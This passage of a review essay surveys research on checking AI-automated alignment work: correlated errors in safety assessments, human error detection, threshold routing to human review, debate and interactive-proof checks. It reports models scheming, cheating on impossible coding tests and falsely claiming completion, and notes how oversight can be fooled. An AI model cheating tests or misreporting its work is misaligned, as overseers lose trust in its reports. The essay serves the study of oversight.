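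Carlsmith proposes first automating the work that experiments can test. AI agents as good as the best human experimenters could then run many studies on how to check the work that experiments can't test. For instance, they could test which kinds of AI assistance help people find errors, or whether a detection method catches models that researchers have deliberately made deceptive. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building such agents won't require a major conceptual advance that experiments can't test. If it does, and people need AI help to make that advance, the plan is circular because it depends on the kind of AI work it was meant to help people check.

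One reader of the essay objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual insight. Two methods of timing how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal can give answers that differ tenfold, and repeating the experiments will only confirm both numbers. Someone has to realise that one method is measuring something else. Carlsmith replied that people could test this explanation once someone had proposed it, which is what matters for evaluation. The reader answered that a person can usually confirm a gap that a model identifies, but can't confirm a model's report that nothing is missing. A memo that overlooks an exception in another law is hard to check for the same reason. Carlsmith responded that companies automating biology or AI development also face this problem and have strong reasons to solve it.

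Another objection was that developers can eventually measure progress in AI capabilities by revenue and try again after a failure. But if they wrongly believe a powerful system is safe, they may not get a second attempt. Carlsmith agrees that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than safety research.

### Convincing safety assessments that are wrong

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (May 2026), by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, is more pessimistic about plans like Carlsmith's. In the plan it examines, each generation of agents helps to produce the evidence that the next is safe. People and agents combine this evidence into an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not *scheming*, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the assessment could be convincing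 and badly wrong even if no agent sabotages it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Some of the necessary tasks have no clear criteria for success. Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to do serious harm just to see what happens, so they use substitutes, such as honesty tests. They then have to judge what the results imply about real behaviour.
2. Human judgment on many of these tasks is systematically flawed, so agents that learn from it will make systematic errors.
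3. Errors in AI research will be harder to spot than errors in human research. Training for human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, use arguments that no person can follow, or write more than anyone can read.
4. Many of the errors will be shared, because the agents have similar training, the reviewers have similar biases and the studies rest on similar assumptions.
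5. There may be no chance to correct the assessment. In most fields, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but here the mistake may come to light only after developers have released a dangerous system.

Studies provide much weaker combined evidence when they share a possible error. Suppose a model seems equally likely to be scheming or not, and each of ten studies doubles the odds that it is not. If the studies are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1, and the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there is a one in ten chance that it is false and the studies provide no evidence either way. The overall chance of scheming is about 5%, some fifty times higher. Ten more studies with the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

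The evidence for the premises is uneven. The first is well supported. For instance, the experts in TASTE often disagreed about safety proposals. For the second, Bowkis and colleagues rely largely on the history of science, including physicists' long belief in an ether that carried light. Si and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They found that expert ratings of research ideas poorly predicted the ratings those ideas received after the experiments.

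For the third premise, Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that many current errors are easy to catch. Their prediction that errors will become harder to catch is plausible but mostly untested. On the fourth premise, Kohli and others have measured correlated errors among model judges, but not across a whole body of research papers. The fifth applies only to failures that give no earlier warning. Bowkis and colleagues make a good case that a misleading assessment is possible, but they don't estimate how likely one is.

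Bowkis and colleagues consider two remedies. The first is to train agents on similar tasks that people can grade, and rely on the skill carrying over to the hard task. To know whether it did, developers would need to grade the hard task itself or understand very well how models generalise. The second is *scalable oversight*, a family of methods that help people supervise work they could not check unaided, often by breaking it into smaller questions. Some of those questions will still need difficult judgments, and existing methods have no good way to combine answers whose errors are correlated.

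They suggest testing both remedies on tasks where the correct answers are known. Non-experts with AI help could judge work that experts can also grade, and agents could tackle research questions that people have answered since the agents' training data ended. They also propose a test in which one team hides errors in a collection of papers and a second team tries to find them.

### How well people find errors

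A good explanation should help a reader tell a right answer from a wrong one. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' explanations do this. They chose 40 moderately difficult mathematics problems and a model's answers to them, half of which were wrong. Nineteen university students who had passed a screening test each judged 16 answers, eight with the model's explanation and eight without. The students had up to four minutes per answer and could not use a calculator or scratch paper.

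The students were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. With only about 150 judgments of each kind, the difference could easily be chance, so the study doesn't show that explanations do harm. It also provides little evidence about work beyond the reader's ability, because these students were already good at judging the answers unaided.

In a larger experiment, three small models served as the readers and judged answers from seven other models. Wrong answers from more accurate models tended to be harder to detect, perhaps partly because a strong model's remaining mistakes are on harder problems. But Zhu and colleagues also followed single models through training. In one, Tulu, training on preferences between responses made errors harder to detect. On wrong answers that had fooled the readers without an explanation, the readers' accuracy fell from 71.7% to 60.2%.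 This provides some support for the claim that training for approval hides mistakes.

Adding new information to explanations reliably helped readers, but rewriting them in a clearer style or making them sound less certain did not. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, notes on where other attempts at the same mathematics problem disagreed raised readers' scores by 0.02 to 0.08. Fact-checking by a stronger model raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09.

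A reader can reject a bad solution without knowing what is wrong with it. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains long solutions with errors marked by experts, which can be used to test both whether a reader recognizes a bad solution and whether they can find the error. The solutions cover medicine, law, science, mathematics, programming and Lojban, an invented language with strict grammar. For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two experts reviewed every sentence of 452 model-written arguments. The experts disagreed about whether there was a problem in 18% of the 4,843 sentences, and the researchers left those sentences out of the tests.

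The table shows how well experts did on the remaining material. The surgery figures are for a majority vote of three clinicians, and the other figures are for individual experts.

| What the expert checked | Right verdict | Named the marked error |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programs | 98.4% | not measured |
| Arguments about whether a program works | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| Arguments with the right verdict but bad reasoning | not measured | 26.4% |
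| Answers to difficult medical questions | 57.7% | 34.4% |
| Sentences about law | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| Sentences about surgery | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 92.3% | 86.7% |

Experts were worst at naming flaws in arguments that reached the right verdict. Models have similar difficulty with flawed positives. However, an argument can contain several flaws, and an expert who found a genuine one got no credit if another expert had marked a different one. A model also decided whether two descriptions matched. The 26.4% therefore understates how often the experts found something wrong.

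The medical result is the most worrying for human oversight. Clinicians accepted 92% of GPT-4's correct answers but caught only 44% of the wrong ones, although they could search the internet and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Rejecting every answer would have been right 72% of the time, because the researchers had chosen questions that GPT-4 mostly got wrong. The clinicians also read GPT-4's argument while forming their own view.

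Partway through, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 had a poor record on these questions. For the one clinician who judged the whole set, agreement with the model fell from 69.1% on the earlier questions to 57.6% on the later ones, while agreement with the answer key rose from 45.6% to 57.6%. The other clinicians' rates hardly changed. Knowing a model's record, which is process-focused evidence in Carlsmith's sense, may therefore help some readers, though the researchers did not assign the warning at random.

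### Sending doubtful cases to a person

If expert checks are slow, it makes sense to save them for the cases where they matter most. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule with two thresholds. A quick grader, such as a model, gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The system accepts answers above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and sends the rest to a stronger check, such as a person.

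They prove that a rule of this form is optimal if *w* is a calibrated probability that the answer is right. Let *K* be the cost of a strong check, *A* the cost of accepting a wrong answer and *B* the cost of rejecting a right one. Accepting an answer has an expected cost of *A*(1 − *w*), and rejecting it has an expected cost of *Bw*. Choosing the cheapest option each time gives the thresholds

$$t_{\text{high}}=1-\frac{K}{A},\qquad t_{\text{low}}=\frac{K}{B}$$

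as long as the lower is below the upper. If a person takes 10 minutes to check an answer, a wrong answer costs 100 minutes to put right and a lost right answer costs 50, the thresholds are 0.9 and 0.2. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers with three different scores:

| Score | Answers | Decision | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 500 | Accept | 15 wrong answers accepted |
| 0.50 | 200 | Send to a person | None, if the person makes no mistakes |
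| 0.05 | 300 | Reject | 15 right answers rejected |

The checks take 2,000 minutes and the mistakes add 2,250, for a total of 4,250, while checking everything would take 10,000. The saving depends on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1, which Kiyani and colleagues call *sharpness*. About 60% of these answers are right, so a grader that scored every answer 0.6 would also be calibrated, but it would send all 1,000 to a person.

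If the grader is overconfident, the rule can let through many wrong answers that no person sees. Suppose the system accepts 500 answers scored 0.97, but only 80% of them are right. It has then accepted 100 wrong answers instead of 15. Kiyani and colleagues therefore also send a small random sample of the clear cases to the strong check and use the results to adjust the thresholds. Checking 25 of the 500 accepted answers at random would reveal about five wrong ones on average, compared with at most one if the scores were accurate.

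The method also has a guarantee that holds however bad the weak grader is, but it takes a lot of data to become useful. If the system randomly checks 5% of the clear cases, the share of wrong answers it accepts could still be about 50 percentage points above the target after 1,000 wrong answers, and about 4 points above after 100,000 (at 95% confidence). In practice, error rates settled near their 15% targets. On small sudoku puzzles with a 1% error target, the method solved 43.1% using 2.87 strong checks per puzzle. Using a strong check on every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks per puzzle, and the weak grader alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the scores were less sharp, two strong checks per problem gave 60% accuracy and 2.8 gave 63.5%.

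In the theory, the strong check is always right. That is reasonable for a program's output or a sudoku grid, but in the medical test, the clinicians who would have served as the strong check missed more than half of the wrong answers.

### Debate and structured questioning

A person who can't judge a whole argument may still be able to question it. In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) reports that judges in experiments have done better after a debate than after questioning a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time. Many of the errors people made with a single model arose because it obscured the relevant evidence.

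Debate could still favour the answer that is easier to defend over the right one. Recchia and colleagues point out that most of these experiments recorded only whether the judge chose correctly, not whether the judge had found the real flaw.

Zhang and colleagues study when questioning a single model can give a guarantee. They borrow from *interactive proofs*, a branch of computer science in which a powerful *prover* tries to convince a weaker *verifier* who can ask questions. In their version, the prover is a language model and the verifier is a person. Each answer the person checks either ends the review or adds a fixed amount of evidence, and the person accepts the claim once there is enough.

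Suppose an organiser wants to check a model's claim that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as "Lee's two sessions do not overlap", draws one at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. The model can't change which requirement the organiser draws or what the records contain.

The guarantee depends on two numbers. Let *q* be an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes a properly executed check, and *c* a lower limit on the chance that the person executes it properly. If they are the same in every round, the probability that a false claim passes *n* checks is at most

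$$\big[1-c(1-q)\big]^n$$

A true claim can also fail a check, because the model may answer badly or the person may make a mistake. If the model answers adequately with probability at least *a* each time, a true claim passes all *n* checks with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. More checks therefore catch more false claims but also reject more true ones.

The method saves work only if a false claim is likely to fail each check. If the schedule has 100 requirements and breaks just one, an organiser who makes no mistakes still needs 299 random draws to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%, while checking the whole list would take 100 checks. If a bad schedule always broke at least ten requirements, 29 draws would be enough.

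Some mathematical claims suit the method much better. To check the product of two large matrices, a person can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones and compare the results. Each check exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, five checks limit false acceptance to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for doing the full multiplication by hand. Both figures depend on assumptions about how often people make mistakes, and a more favourable assumption about the full multiplication lowers its limit to 3.4%.

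For a legal memo, nobody has a complete list of the places where an exception might be, so overseers can't sample them at random and *q* is unknown. Questions can still uncover mistakes, but passing them gives no guarantee.

Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations on difficult exam questions, with a second model as the verifier. Answers the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others. In two stress tests, the researchers told the prover to defend a wrong answer, and the verifier rejected most of these defences. No people took part, so the tests don't show how often a person would be fooled.

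### Practical rules and their costs

The easiest precaution is to give agents work that can be checked against an external reference before work that can't, as Carlsmith recommends. This leaves some of the most important questions to people, who will have more results to interpret and no more time to do it.

Overseers should compare a random sample of the work with a reference where one exists, including work a grader has already accepted. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, 59 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong answer. Showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 checks with no errors. Most of these checks only confirm good work, and overseers need a new sample whenever the model or the type of task changes. In research, the nearest equivalent is to repeat a randomly chosen experiment, which may take as many resources as the original.

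A grader should be independent of the system it grades, because models can share mistakes and some rate their own writing too highly. Choosing a grader from a different developer is not enough to establish independence, so overseers have to measure how often the grader and the system fail on the same items, using items with known answers. The most independent grader available may not be the most accurate.

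Human reviewers need testing too. An overseer can mix solutions with known flaws into their work, including some that reach the right answer, and ask them to name the flaw as well as give a verdict. Good test items take a lot of work to make. Recchia and colleagues began with 187 expert-written solutions to university-level problems, planted errors in them and kept only 95 after checking each by hand. The tests also take up reviewers' time with solutions that nobody needs.

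Developers who want to monitor a model through its reasoning trace should avoid rewarding or penalising what it writes there, since that can make the trace less informative. They give up a training signal that might have improved the reasoning, but any bad reasoning will still be there for someone to read.
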